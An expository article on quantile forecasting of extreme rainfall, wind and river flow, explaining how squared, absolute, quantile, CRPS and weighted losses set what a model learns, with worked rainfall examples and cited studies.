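# Quantile forecasting of extreme environmental events, and how the choice of loss changes what a model learns

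## What quantile forecasts are and why rare events need them

A quantile forecast gives the value that an uncertain quantity will stay at or below with a stated probability. The 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's rainfall, also called the 90th percentile or P90, is the amount that the rain has about a 10% chance of exceeding. Forecasters of rain, wind, river flow and heat use quantiles because unlikely outcomes cause most of the damage, and a single best guess leaves them out.

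Given everything known that morning, a forecaster might judge eleven rainfall totals equally likely at one place on one day: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20, 45 and 120 mm. Their mean is 20 mm, their median is 5 mm, their 10th percentile is 1 mm and their 90th percentile is 45 mm. All four are correct summaries of the same forecast, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of the day. Only two of the eleven totals exceed the mean, and the 120 mm total alone contributes almost 11 of the mean's 20 mm.

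Suppose the streets flood at 100 mm. The chance of that is one in eleven, or 9%, and none of the four summaries contains it. A day on which all eleven outcomes lay between 18 and 22 mm could have the same mean and no chance of a flood. P90 does better than the mean, but it can also miss the risk. If the 120 were 50, the chance of a flood would drop to zero, while the median and both percentiles would stay the same. The probability of more than 100 mm gives the flood risk, but only for people who flood at 100 mm. Someone whose cellar fills at 40 mm has a two in eleven chance of flooding. The full spread of outcomes, or enough quantiles to approximate it, would serve both.

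### Distributions, quantiles and exceedances

The eleven outcomes and their probabilities form a conditional distribution, meaning the range of possible outcomes given what is known when the forecast is made. A data-driven environmental model tries to learn such distributions from past records. It fits a relation between earlier measurements, such as radar images or upstream flow, and what happened next, rather than solving the equations of the atmosphere or the river. Such models are now routine. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a data-driven ensemble, a set of 51 parallel forecasts, beside its physics-based system since July 2025. The data-driven ensemble is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but over its first five months the physics-based system's raw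 wind forecasts were substantially better at more than 9,000 weather stations.

The historical record contains only one outcome for each day, so any such model has to infer the distribution from many days that looked alike beforehand but ended differently. Which feature of the distribution it predicts depends on its loss function (the penalty for errors during training), which the next section discusses.

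The exact definition of a quantile needs a little care when outcomes come in lumps. For a probability level τ (tau), the conditional quantile is the smallest value q for which the probability of an outcome at or below q, given the information x, is at least τ. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), a paper that estimates the height of forests by remote sensing, writes it as

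Q_τ(x) = inf{ q : P(y ≤ q | x) ≥ τ }.

In the example, nine of the eleven outcomes are at or below 20 mm, which is 82% and less than the 90% needed for P90. Ten are at or below 45 mm, which is 91%, so P90 is 45 mm.

The quantiles at every level between 0 and 1 describe a whole distribution, but in practice a model predicts only some of them. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, use nineteen, from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps. The usual shortcut is to assume a bell curve and predict only its mean and spread. They found that this was nearly good enough for daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations, but that the quantile network strongly outperformed the bell-curve network for satellite measurements of rain. Rainfall cannot be negative and has a long upper tail, like the eleven outcomes above, so the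 case for quantiles is much stronger for rain than for ordinary temperatures.

An exceedance is an outcome above a forecast quantile. The word also covers outcomes above a fixed threshold, such as the 100 mm at which the streets flood, so the level exceeded must always be specified. If 120 mm falls on the example day, the outcome exceeds P90, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because a P90 that rain never exceeded would be too high. A fault can be detected only over many days. A forecast is calibrated, or reliable, when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that over many days about one outcome in ten is above P90.

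The share of observations below each forecast quantile should equal the quantile's level. *Methods for verifying quantile forecasts* (Bremnes, 2004) demonstrates this check on 239 wind speed forecasts for Torungen lighthouse in Norway.

| Forecast quantile | Share of observations below it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 54.1% |
| 75% | 76.2% |
| 95% | 92.3% |

In the middle of the distribution, the observed frequencies are close to the forecast ones. At the top, 7.7% of the observations exceeded a value that only 5% should exceed. With 239 independent cases, chance alone would typically shift that figure by about 1.4 percentage points, so the gap is only suggestive. Forecasts of rarer events are harder to check, because a few hundred cases may contain no exceedances.

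A forecast can be calibrated and still useless, so it should also be sharp, meaning that its distribution is narrow. Kocsis and Baran follow the usual statement of the goal, "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because a narrow distribution is useful only if outcomes fall inside it as often as they should.

### A high percentile of today is not an extreme day

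Climate scientists also use percentiles, but in a different sense that is easily confused with this one. The *Glossary* of Meereisportal, a German website on sea ice, defines an extreme weather event as one normally as rare as, or rarer than, the 10th or 90th percentile of the observed distribution for that place and season. This is a climatological percentile, which is calculated from all past outcomes and does not change from day to day. The P90 of a quantile forecast is conditional, meaning that it applies to one day and depends on that day's information.

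Suppose the climatological 90th percentile of daily rain at the example's location is 15 mm. We can compare the running example with two more invented days, one calm and one stormy. On the calm day, the eleven equally likely outcomes are eight zeros, then 1, 2 and 6 mm. On the stormy day, they are 10, 18, 25, 32, 40, 55, 70, 85, 100, 130 and 190 mm.

| Day | P10 | Median | P90 | Chance of more than 15 mm |
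|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0 mm | 0 mm | 2 mm | none |
| Running example | 1 mm | 5 mm | 45 mm | 3 in 11 |
| Stormy day | 18 mm | 55 mm | 130 mm | 10 in 11 |

On the calm day P90 is a drizzle, and the one outcome above it, 6 mm, would be harmless. On the stormy day even P10 is far into the climatological extremes. Exceeding the conditional P90 is therefore a one-in-ten event in calm weather and in storms alike, whereas days that exceed the climatological percentile cluster in stormy weather. A good P90 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything special about floods, because most of the exceedances it learned from were probably on unremarkable days.

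The Aare at Bern illustrates what a conditional forecast can add. Swiss authorities publish a 100-year level for the river, the flow it should exceed once a century on average. With 365 days in a year, this is a climatological quantile at level 1 − 1/36,500. An engineer needs that number to choose the height of a dam, but it doesn't help a duty officer decide about tomorrow, because it is the same every day. It can also go out of date. From 1999 on, the river several times exceeded the level estimated from the 1930–1958 records.

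Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, built the conditional counterpart, a neural network that forecasts very high quantiles of the next day's river flow at Bern. Its inputs are the preceding ten days of flow at Bern and at an upstream station, together with rainfall at six places. They trained it on the records of 1930–1958 and ran it on the years up to 2014 without retraining. In August 2005 Bern had the largest flood since its records began. On 21 August, the day before the river first passed the 100-year level, the network's forecast probability of passing it was 920 times the static value. After similar conditions on 2 August, the network had shown no exceptional risk, and the river did not pass the level the next day.

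If the static chance of exceeding the 100-year level on any one day is 1 in 36,500, then 920 times that is only about 2.5%. So even on the day before a record flood, the network's next-day P90 and P95 were both below the 100-year level, and only a percentile of about 97.5 or higher would have reached it. P90 is too low for the rarest events, so a forecaster needs either much higher quantiles or the probability of exceeding a fixed level. Estimating those requires a tool from extreme value theory, because few or no past days are that extreme.

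One flood is weak evidence, but Pasche and Engelke also counted exceedances over the whole test period and found the network fairly well calibrated, with slightly too many exceedances. The official forecasts of 2005 underestimated the flood and led to late warnings, partly because forecasters did not trust the rainfall amounts their models predicted. The exact official forecasts are no longer available, so they cannot be compared directly with the network's.

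### From economics to rainfall

The method behind these forecasts came from economics. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that a simple minimisation problem whose solution is an ordinary sample quantile extends to linear regression. Ordinary regression fits a line to the average outcome for each value of the predictors, while quantile regression fits a line to any chosen quantile, so the line for the 90th percentile can rise steeply where the line for the median hardly rises. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, an introduction for economists, applied the method to chief executives' pay, food spending and the birthweight of infants.

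Linear models describe weather and financial markets poorly. Taylor (2000), in *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density*, used a neural network instead to estimate the tails of exchange-rate returns, which banks need to work out how much they could lose. Brettin and Zanna trace the first neural networks with a quantile loss to work by White in 1992.

According to Friederichs and Hense (2007), in *A probabilistic forecast approach for daily precipitation totals*, John Bjørnar Bremnes of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute was the first to apply quantile regression to rainfall in numerical weather prediction, in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Precipitation in Terms of Quantiles Using NWP Model Output* (2004). Friederichs and Hense forecast daily rain at German stations from large-scale weather patterns. To handle the many days with exactly zero rain,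 they assumed a hidden quantity that can drop below zero and is observed only when it is positive. Their forecasts were reliable and scored 20% to 50% better than climatological quantiles issued every day.

Alex Cannon, of Canada's environment ministry, combined the two lines of work in 2011 in a quantile neural network for downscaling rainfall, which means inferring local rain from coarse large-scale fields. The manual for his software, *Quantile Regression Neural Network* (Cannon, 2024), credits Taylor for the network and Friederichs and Hense for the treatment of zeros. One of its worked examples estimates the 75th percentile of daily rain at Vancouver airport.

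The tools all existed by 2011, but environmental scientists did not adopt them widely. In January 2026, Brettin and Zanna could still find only a few studies in the geosciences that used quantile neural networks. They suggest that people may have been put off by small samples and because separately predicted quantiles tend to come out in the wrong order. That has begun to change. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) combines deep learning with a conventional rainfall-runoff model to forecast river flow at the 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 quantiles. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) uses quantile regression for the bulk of its distribution of faults. The canopy-height paper applies the method to a problem outside weather.

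Despite its revival, quantile regression is not always the best method. When Kocsis and Baran used it to correct the European centre's wind forecasts, a method that assumes wind speeds follow a bell curve cut off at zero did better on most measures, especially at short lead times.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who report that a new loss "improves" forecasts of extremes may mean that the model detects more of the extreme events, that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely, or that its forecasts are closer, on average, to what happened.

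A forecaster can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. One who forecast 120 mm on every day like the running example would detect every flood but raise a false alarm on ten days out of eleven. One who issued the climatological 90th percentile every morning would be reliable over the years, because rain exceeds that value one day in ten, but would never distinguish a calm day from a storm. One who always forecast the median of 5 mm would usually be close but would miss every flood.

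van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, provide a real case. They trained the same neural network with different losses to predict the next hour of rain over the Netherlands from radar. Consider rain of at least 10 mm per hour. The network they trained on squared error had a hit rate (the share of observed events that it forecast) of 7%. The P95 output of the network they trained on quantiles had a hit rate of 56%. That is a great many more detections. The false alarm ratio, the share of forecast events that did not happen, also rose, from 76% to 83%. On accuracy the evidence comes from a different output of the quantile network, its median, whose mean squared error was 8.6% lower than that of the network trained on squared error. On reliability there is no evidence either way, since none of their measures counts how often the rain actually exceeded P90 or P95.

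## What squared, absolute and quantile losses each teach a model

The losses in van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's radar experiment led to such different forecasts because each loss has its own target, the feature of the distribution that minimizes the expected loss when used as the forecast.

### Three losses and their targets

Let q be the forecast and y the outcome. The losses for a single forecast are:

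- squared error: (y − q)²
- absolute error: |y − q|
- quantile loss at level τ: τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Averaging squared errors over many forecasts gives the mean squared error (MSE), and averaging absolute errors gives the mean absolute error (MAE). At τ = 0.9, the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is 9 for a forecast that is 10 mm too low and 1 for one that is 10 mm too high. At τ = 0.5 the loss is 5 in either case, which is half the absolute error, so the same forecast minimizes the absolute error and the 0.5 quantile loss.

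A loss's target is the forecast that minimizes the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible outcomes. If raising a forecast slightly lowers the expected loss, the forecast is too low. If raising it increases the expected loss, the forecast is already high enough. The target is the point where the slope of the expected loss changes from negative to positive.

For squared error, one outcome y contributes a slope of 2(q − y). Averaging over the outcomes gives 2(q − mean), which is zero when the forecast q equals the mean.

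With absolute error, raising the forecast q by 1 mm adds 1 mm of error for every outcome below it and removes 1 mm for every outcome above it. If F(q) is the probability of an outcome at or below q, the slope of the expected error is F(q) − (1 − F(q)), or 2F(q) − 1. The slope is zero at the median, where F(q) is one half.

Quantile loss works the same way, except that the outcomes below the forecast count 1 − τ each and those above it count τ each. As *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021), a paper on predicting histograms, works out, the slope is

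(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ,

which is zero where F(q) = τ, at the τ quantile.

This result for a single day also holds when a model forecasts many days, each from its own inputs. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* states that, of all functions from inputs to forecasts, the one that returns the τ quantile for every input has the smallest expected quantile loss. Likewise, the function that returns the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error.

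We can check this on the eleven equally likely rainfall totals (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20, 45 and 120 mm). The table shows each loss summed over the eleven totals for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm (median) | 15,163 | **195** | 163.5 |
| 20 mm (mean) | **12,688** | 250 | 125 |
| 45 mm (P90) | 19,563 | 425 | **102.5** |
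| 120 mm (largest outcome) | 122,688 | 1,100 | 110 |

For the forecast of 45 mm in the last column, only the 120 mm outcome is higher, by 75 mm, which adds 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 to the loss. The other outcomes are lower by a total of 350 mm, which adds 0.1 × 350 = 35. The total loss is 102.5.

The total loss rises more steeply below its minimum at 45 mm than above it. Just below 45 mm, two outcomes lie above the forecast and nine at or below it, so each extra millimetre lowers the total by 2 × 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. Just above 45 mm, each extra millimetre raises it by only 10 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a P90 forecast of 60 mm would add only 1.5 to the total. If τ were 10/11 instead of 0.9, the loss would be flat between 45 and 120 mm, and every forecast in that range would be equally good. At τ = 0.95 the minimum is at 120 mm. Flat stretches like this appear where outcomes are sparse, usually in the upper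 tail, and are one reason why models often estimate high quantiles imprecisely.

### How often, but not how badly

If the 120 mm outcome is replaced with 240 mm, the mean rises from 20 to 30.9 mm. The median is still 5 mm and P90 is still 45 mm, because the number of outcomes on each side of them has not changed. The quantile loss of the 45 mm forecast rises from 102.5 to 210.5, but the losses of all forecasts up to 120 mm rise by the same 108, so 45 mm is still the best forecast.

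A quantile thus shows how often rain exceeds a value, but not by how much. This is a serious limitation for flood warnings, since 120 and 240 mm of rain cause very different disasters. It also protects the forecast from bad data. If the 240 mm came from a faulty gauge, a P90 forecast would be unaffected, while the mean would be off by more than half.

A higher quantile would reflect the change, since P95 moves from 120 to 240 mm, but it too is unaffected by how extreme the outcomes beyond it are. The natural measure of severity is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which in this example rises from 113 to 222 mm. This average is widely used in finance, where it is called conditional value-at-risk. However, Gneiting (2009) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no loss has this average, taken by itself, as its target, so a model cannot be trained on it directly.

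An example shows why, using the wettest half of outcomes instead of the wettest tenth. One place gets exactly 10 mm every day. Another gets 20 mm on one day in four and nothing otherwise. In both places the average of the wettest half is 10 mm. If some loss had this average as its target, 10 mm would be the best forecast for each place. Suppose we toss a coin each day to choose the place, without telling the forecaster the result. The expected loss is the average of the two places' expected losses, so 10 mm would still be the best forecast. But the mixture gives 20 mm on an eighth of days, 10 mm on half and nothing on the rest, so the average of its wettest half is 12.5 mm. The best forecast under this loss would not match the average it was supposed to target, so no such loss can exist.

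A forecaster who needs severity therefore has to get it from several quantiles, or from a model of the whole tail.

### Learning a quantile from single outcomes

Each day has only one outcome, so van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon compared all three outputs of their quantile network with the same observed rain map. The outputs differ only because the loss weights overprediction and underprediction differently for each one.

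During training, an algorithm adjusts each output in the direction that would reduce its loss, and the slope of the loss sets the strength of the adjustment. With quantile loss, an outcome above the forecast pushes the forecast up with strength τ, and an outcome below it pushes the forecast down with strength 1 − τ, regardless of the size of the error.

Suppose a network's P90 output is 30 mm on days like the running example. Over eleven such days, the 45 and 120 mm outcomes each pull the output up with a force of 0.9, and the other nine each pull it down with a force of 0.1. The totals are 1.8 up and 0.9 down, so the output rises. Once it passes 45 mm, one outcome pulls up with 0.9 and ten pull down with a total of 1.0, so the output slowly sinks back. The forces balance when the rain exceeds the output one time in ten, so the network learns a frequency without being given one.

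Under squared error, each outcome pulls on the forecast with a force equal to twice its distance from the forecast. At a forecast of 20 mm, the 120 mm outcome pulls up with force 200 and the 45 mm outcome with force 50, and together they balance the downward pull of the eight drier days. If the 120 mm outcome were 240 mm, its pull would more than double, whereas its pull on the P90 output would still be 0.9.

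At τ = 0.999, quantile loss pulls a forecast up with force 0.999 when the observed value lies above it, and down with force 0.001 when the value lies below. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes this as a 999-fold asymmetry. People often take the ratio to mean that the loss amplifies extreme events 999 times, but an extreme event above the forecast pulls on a P99.9 output only about twice as hard as on a median output, with force 0.999 instead of 0.5. Nearly all of the asymmetry comes from the downward pull of ordinary days, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001.

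Quantile loss gives a model only a weak training signal for very high quantiles. When the output for quantile τ is at its correct level, outcomes above it occur with probability 1 − τ and produce a gradient of size τ, while outcomes below it occur with probability τ and produce a gradient of size 1 − τ in the opposite direction. The average size of the gradient is therefore 2τ(1 − τ), which is 0.5 for the median and about 0.002 for P99.9, a difference of about 250 times. Multiplying the P99.9 loss by a constant would enlarge its gradients without changing the target, but in a network with several outputs it would also give P99.9 more influence over the shared layers at the expense of the other outputs.

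Najafi and colleagues had about 12,400 training days, so a correct P99.9 at any one location would have been exceeded on only about a dozen of them. They listed getting enough training signal in the upper tail as a separate problem, and gave wet days six times the weight in the loss for their three upper outputs. They would probably not have needed this if the quantile loss had already amplified those days 999 times. This weighting also shifts the quantile that the outputs learn to predict.

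### Why forecasts fall short on extreme days

Squared and absolute error are symmetric, so they give the same penalty to overestimates and underestimates of the same size. Both target the centre of the distribution, which is rarely extreme. On the example day, a perfect squared-error model forecasts the mean, 20 mm, and a perfect absolute-error model forecasts the median, 5 mm. If 120 mm then falls, both forecasts are far too low, but they are still the correct mean and median of that day's distribution.

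Najafi and colleagues found that their network's median output detected only 14 of 2,111 cases in Florida of at least 200 mm of rain in a day. They attribute this to the true conditional median being low at most locations.

Judging a forecast only on days that turned out to be extreme makes its shortfall look systematic. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, proved that even an ideal forecast of the mean under-predicts on average when we keep only the outcomes above a threshold. The forecast averages over both the high outcomes we keep and the low outcomes we discard, so the mean of the outcomes we keep is higher than the forecast. Raising the threshold never narrows this gap.

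The running example shows the effect. The forecast is 20 mm each time.

| Outcomes kept | Their mean | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 20 mm | 0 |
| Above 15 mm | 61.7 mm | −41.7 mm |
| Above 30 mm | 82.5 mm | −62.5 mm |
| Above 100 mm | 120 mm | −100 mm |

The first row shows that the model has no bias, but a critic who saw only the last three rows might conclude that it cannot forecast heavy rain and does worse as events become more severe. Researchers call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by predicting disaster every day. It applies to quantiles too, since even a correct P90 is, by definition, too low on every day when rainfall exceeds it.

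Symmetric losses also make forecasts vary less than the weather does from day to day and from place to place. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) derives the size of this effect for squared error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has a correlation ρ with them, the expected squared error is smallest when the forecast's standard deviation equals ρ. To minimize squared error, a forecast with a correlation of 0.6 should therefore vary only 60% as much as the weather.

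Global weather models show such damping, though its size depends on more than the loss. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) examined a pressure variable that helps identify tornado conditions. Pangu-Weather, trained with a form of absolute error, compressed the variable's variability by 9.7%, while two versions of FengWu, trained with squared error, compressed it by 16–18%. A fourth model, FuXi Weather, compressed it by only 1.0%.

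A network may also under-forecast because it had too few examples or too little capacity. To tell whether a model has such a fault, we can group days by the forecast instead of by the observed rainfall. On days when a squared-error model forecasts 20 mm, rainfall should average 20 mm. If it averages 30 mm, the model's forecasts are too low even as estimates of the mean.

### Consistent losses

A loss is consistent for a feature of the distribution if, whatever the distribution is, no other forecast has a smaller expected loss than that feature. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast does worse. In Gneiting's notation, S is consistent for the feature T if

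E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every distribution of the outcome Y, every value t of the feature under that distribution, and every alternative forecast x. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median and quantile loss for its quantile.

The choice of loss matters as much for judging forecasts as for training them. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knew how the data were generated and forecast the true mean each day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast.

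The statistician lost because she forecast the mean when a different quantity would have minimized the expected loss. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but forecast the quantity that minimized the expected value of whichever loss applied, had the best score every time.

The same reversal appears in the rainfall table. The median has a lower absolute error than the mean (195 against 250) but a higher squared error (15,163 against 12,688). *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) makes the general point that median-trained and mean-trained models swap ranks in this way whenever the outcomes are asymmetric. Even a perfect P90 forecast does far worse than the mean on squared error. Gneiting found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers he counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error, so a good new quantile model could easily look worse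 than an older model when the two are compared.

A target usually has many consistent losses. For the τ quantile, they all apply quantile loss to g(y) and g(q) instead of y and q, where g is a function that never decreases. Modellers often convert rain to log(1 + rain) before training, and quantile loss still targets the correct quantile after this conversion, because the 90th percentile of log(1 + rain) is log(1 + the 90th percentile of rain).

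With squared error, by contrast, training on the logarithm of rainfall changes what the model forecasts. In the running example, the mean of log(1 + rain), converted back to millimetres, is 7.1 mm, while the mean rainfall is 20 mm. A modeller who trains this way and converts the output back will therefore under-forecast mean rainfall by almost two thirds on a day like this one.

Weighting squared error or making it asymmetric also changes which statistic the model learns to predict. Asymmetric squared error, for example, targets an expectile, a kind of lopsided mean.

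### From quantile loss to the CRPS

A forecaster who issues a whole distribution needs a score for all of it. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and y is what happened, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score measures the distance between the forecast distribution and a sudden step at the outcome, so smaller is better. For a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error.

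The CRPS is also quantile loss added up over every level. If Q(τ) is the forecast's τ quantile, then

CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ (quantile loss of Q(τ) at level τ) dτ.

*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits the identity to Laio and Tamea (2007). The derivation takes only a few steps.

1. At a point z above the outcome, the integrand is (1 − F(z))². This equals the integral of 2(1 − τ) over all levels τ from F(z) to 1.
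2. The levels above F(z) are those whose forecast quantile lies above z. A quantile Q(τ) above the outcome therefore contributes 2(1 − τ) at every point between y and Q(τ), for a total of 2(1 − τ)(Q(τ) − y). That is twice its quantile loss.
3. Below the outcome the integrand is F(z)², which equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(z). By the same reasoning, each quantile below the outcome contributes 2τ(y − Q(τ)), which is again twice its quantile loss.

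The true quantile minimises the expected loss at each level, so the true distribution minimises the expected CRPS. A score with this property is called proper. In the running example, the correct distribution has an average CRPS of 14.1 mm. The median, which is the best single-value forecast, averages 17.7 mm, and the mean averages 22.7 mm.

In practice a model predicts a limited number of quantiles, so the integral becomes a sum. Training on quantile loss at many evenly spaced levels is therefore close to training on the CRPS. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) scores quantile forecasts with such a sum, over whichever levels are available. Two of the four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2, were trained on a version of the CRPS.

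The link also shows why the CRPS is a weak test of forecasts of extremes. In the running example, the average loss of the correct quantile is 8.9 at the median and 9.3 at P90, but only 1.0 at P99 and 0.1 at P99.9. All the levels above 0.99 together contribute about 0.01 mm to the average CRPS of 14.1 mm, so a model could get them badly wrong and barely change its score. Brettin and Zanna noticed the same imbalance between levels in their sum of nineteen quantile losses and reweighted the levels to even it out.

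### When the choice of loss would not matter

In theory, the choice of loss could be unimportant. If a model forecasts a whole distribution, can match the true one for every input, and has unlimited data and a training algorithm that finds the best fit, every strictly proper score would lead it to the same distribution. We could then read off the mean, P90 or the chance of more than 100 mm.

A weaker version holds for a model that forecasts one number. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) cites a theorem that, if the form of the model is correct, a loss recovers the right model if and only if it is consistent for the target. All strictly consistent losses for the mean would therefore lead to the same model, but a loss for the median would still lead to a different one.

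Real forecasts rarely meet these conditions, and their rankings can then depend on which consistent loss we choose, as Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) observe in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, following the economist Andrew Patton.

One reason is that the model may be too simple to fit every part of the distribution, in which case the loss determines which parts it fits best. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) used a CRPS that gave more weight to high winds to train linear models that correct wind forecasts for the Netherlands. The models became better on extreme winds and worse on ordinary ones, a trade-off that would not have arisen with a model of the correct form.

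Data are also sparsest in the tail, which makes extreme quantiles hard to estimate. The typical error of a quantile estimated from M independent outcomes is about √(τ(1 − τ)/M) divided by the probability density at the quantile, so the error is large in the tail, where density is low. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) uses this formula for much the same purpose. The next table applies it to 1,000 similar days on which rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm, whose tail is thinner than that of most real rain.

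| Quantile | True value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.9 mm | 0.3 mm |
| P90 | 23.0 mm | 0.9 mm |
| P99 | 46.1 mm | 3.1 mm |
| P99.9 | 69.1 mm | 10.0 mm |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because only about one day in 1,000 exceeds P99.9. Even 1,000 similar days is a generous assumption, since no two weather situations are the same. Assuming ample data is usually reasonable at the median but not at P99.9.

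Two losses with the same target can produce different models. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, compared squared error with the Tweedie deviance, a loss built for quantities such as rain that are often exactly zero and otherwise positive and skewed. The slope of the Tweedie deviance for a forecast μ and observation y is 2(μ − y)/μᵖ, which is the slope of squared error divided by μᵖ. Hunt estimated p, a number between 1 and 2, from the data. Averaged over a given day's distribution, both slopes are zero when μ is the mean, so both losses target the mean.

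Hunt trained the same network with squared-error and Tweedie losses to infer fine-scale rain over Beijing from coarse fields. The Tweedie version detected about 60% of rain above the 99th percentile, against 50% for the squared-error version. Both losses target the conditional mean, so the difference must come from training. The Tweedie loss divides each error's gradient by μᵖ, where μ is the forecast mean. This gives errors less weight where the forecast is already wet and more where it is dry, so a network with limited data and capacity learns a different fit.

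Hunt's explanation is that squared error assumes errors that follow a bell curve, and therefore penalises misses of rare heavy rain too little. But squared error targets the mean for any distribution with a finite variance, and the penalty is not obviously too small. At the 20 mm forecast in the running example, the single 120 mm outcome accounts for 79% of the total squared error. The more plausible problem is that a few enormous errors dominate the training signal and make it noisy.

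The radar experiment gives the clearest evidence that theory alone can't predict which network will forecast better. The median output of van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's quantile network had a lower squared error than a network trained on squared error. No forecast can have a smaller expected squared error than the true conditional mean, so the squared-error network must have been far from learning that mean. The researchers, who had 5,734 training sequences, suggest that learning the upper quantiles helped the layers that all the outputs share. If so, a loss can improve a forecast by changing what the network learns about rain in general, apart from the target it sets.

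## Other losses that push a model towards extremes

Some other losses, like quantile loss, make a model forecast more rain, wind or flow than squared error does. Most of them change the target, often to a quantity that is hard to interpret. A few keep the target and change only which errors count most during training. A higher forecast on the day of a flood looks like progress in both cases, so it helps to work out what the forecast means under each loss.

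### Weighting errors by what was observed

The simplest alternative multiplies each error by a weight w(y) that depends on the observed outcome. The slope of the weighted squared error is the sum of 2w(y)(q − y) over the outcomes, which is zero at the weighted mean:

q = Σ w(y)·y / Σ w(y).

Suppose outcomes of 20 mm or more get weight 5 and all others weight 1. In the running example, the eight smaller totals add up to 35 mm and the three larger ones to 185 mm. The best forecast under weighted squared error is (35 + 5 × 185) / (8 + 5 × 3) = 41.7 mm, up from 20 mm without weights. The same weights move the best forecast under absolute error from 5 to 20 mm, and P90 under quantile loss from 45 to 120 mm.

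These are the mean, median and P90 of a different distribution, in which the probability of 20 mm or more is 15/23 (65%) instead of 3/11 (27%). Including each heavy-rain day five times in the training record would have the same effect. Anyone who reads 41.7 mm as the expected rainfall will overestimate it by a factor of two.

We cannot correct this distortion by subtracting a fixed amount, because its size varies from day to day. The table applies the same weights to the calm and stormy days from the first section.

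| Day | Mean rainfall | Forecast with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Running example | 20 mm | 41.7 mm |
| Stormy day | 68.6 mm | 77.9 mm |

On the calm day no outcome reaches 20 mm, so the weights have no effect. On the stormy day nine of the eleven outcomes reach it, so nearly all of them get the same weight. The distortion is worst when heavy rain is possible but unlikely, which is when a forecaster most needs the odds to be right. Threshold-weighted scores avoid this problem by weighting parts of the forecast distribution instead of the observed outcome.

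Scheepens, Schicker and colleagues, in *Adapting a deep convolutional RNN model with imbalanced regression loss*, tried such weights on wind. Their network took twelve hourly wind maps of central Europe and forecast the next twelve. The weight was 1 for winds below the local median and rose in inverse proportion to the share of stronger winds, up to 50 at the local 99th percentile. They tested on two years that the network had not seen. These are the scores for winds above the 99th percentile:

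| Score | Absolute error | Weighted absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.419 | 0.583 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.279 | 0.473 |
| Forecast events per observed event | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| Threat score | 0.361 | 0.383 |

The threat score divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The weighted network forecast almost twice as many events, so it caught many more events and raised many more false alarms. Its threat score improved slightly. No weighted loss beat plain absolute error on that score at any threshold from the median to the 95th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, the weighted network had a hit rate of 26%, compared with 27% for repeating the last observed map.

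The typical error fell by a third on winds between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and rose by 11% on winds between the median and the 75th percentile. The improvement on strong winds is weak evidence because of the forecaster's dilemma.

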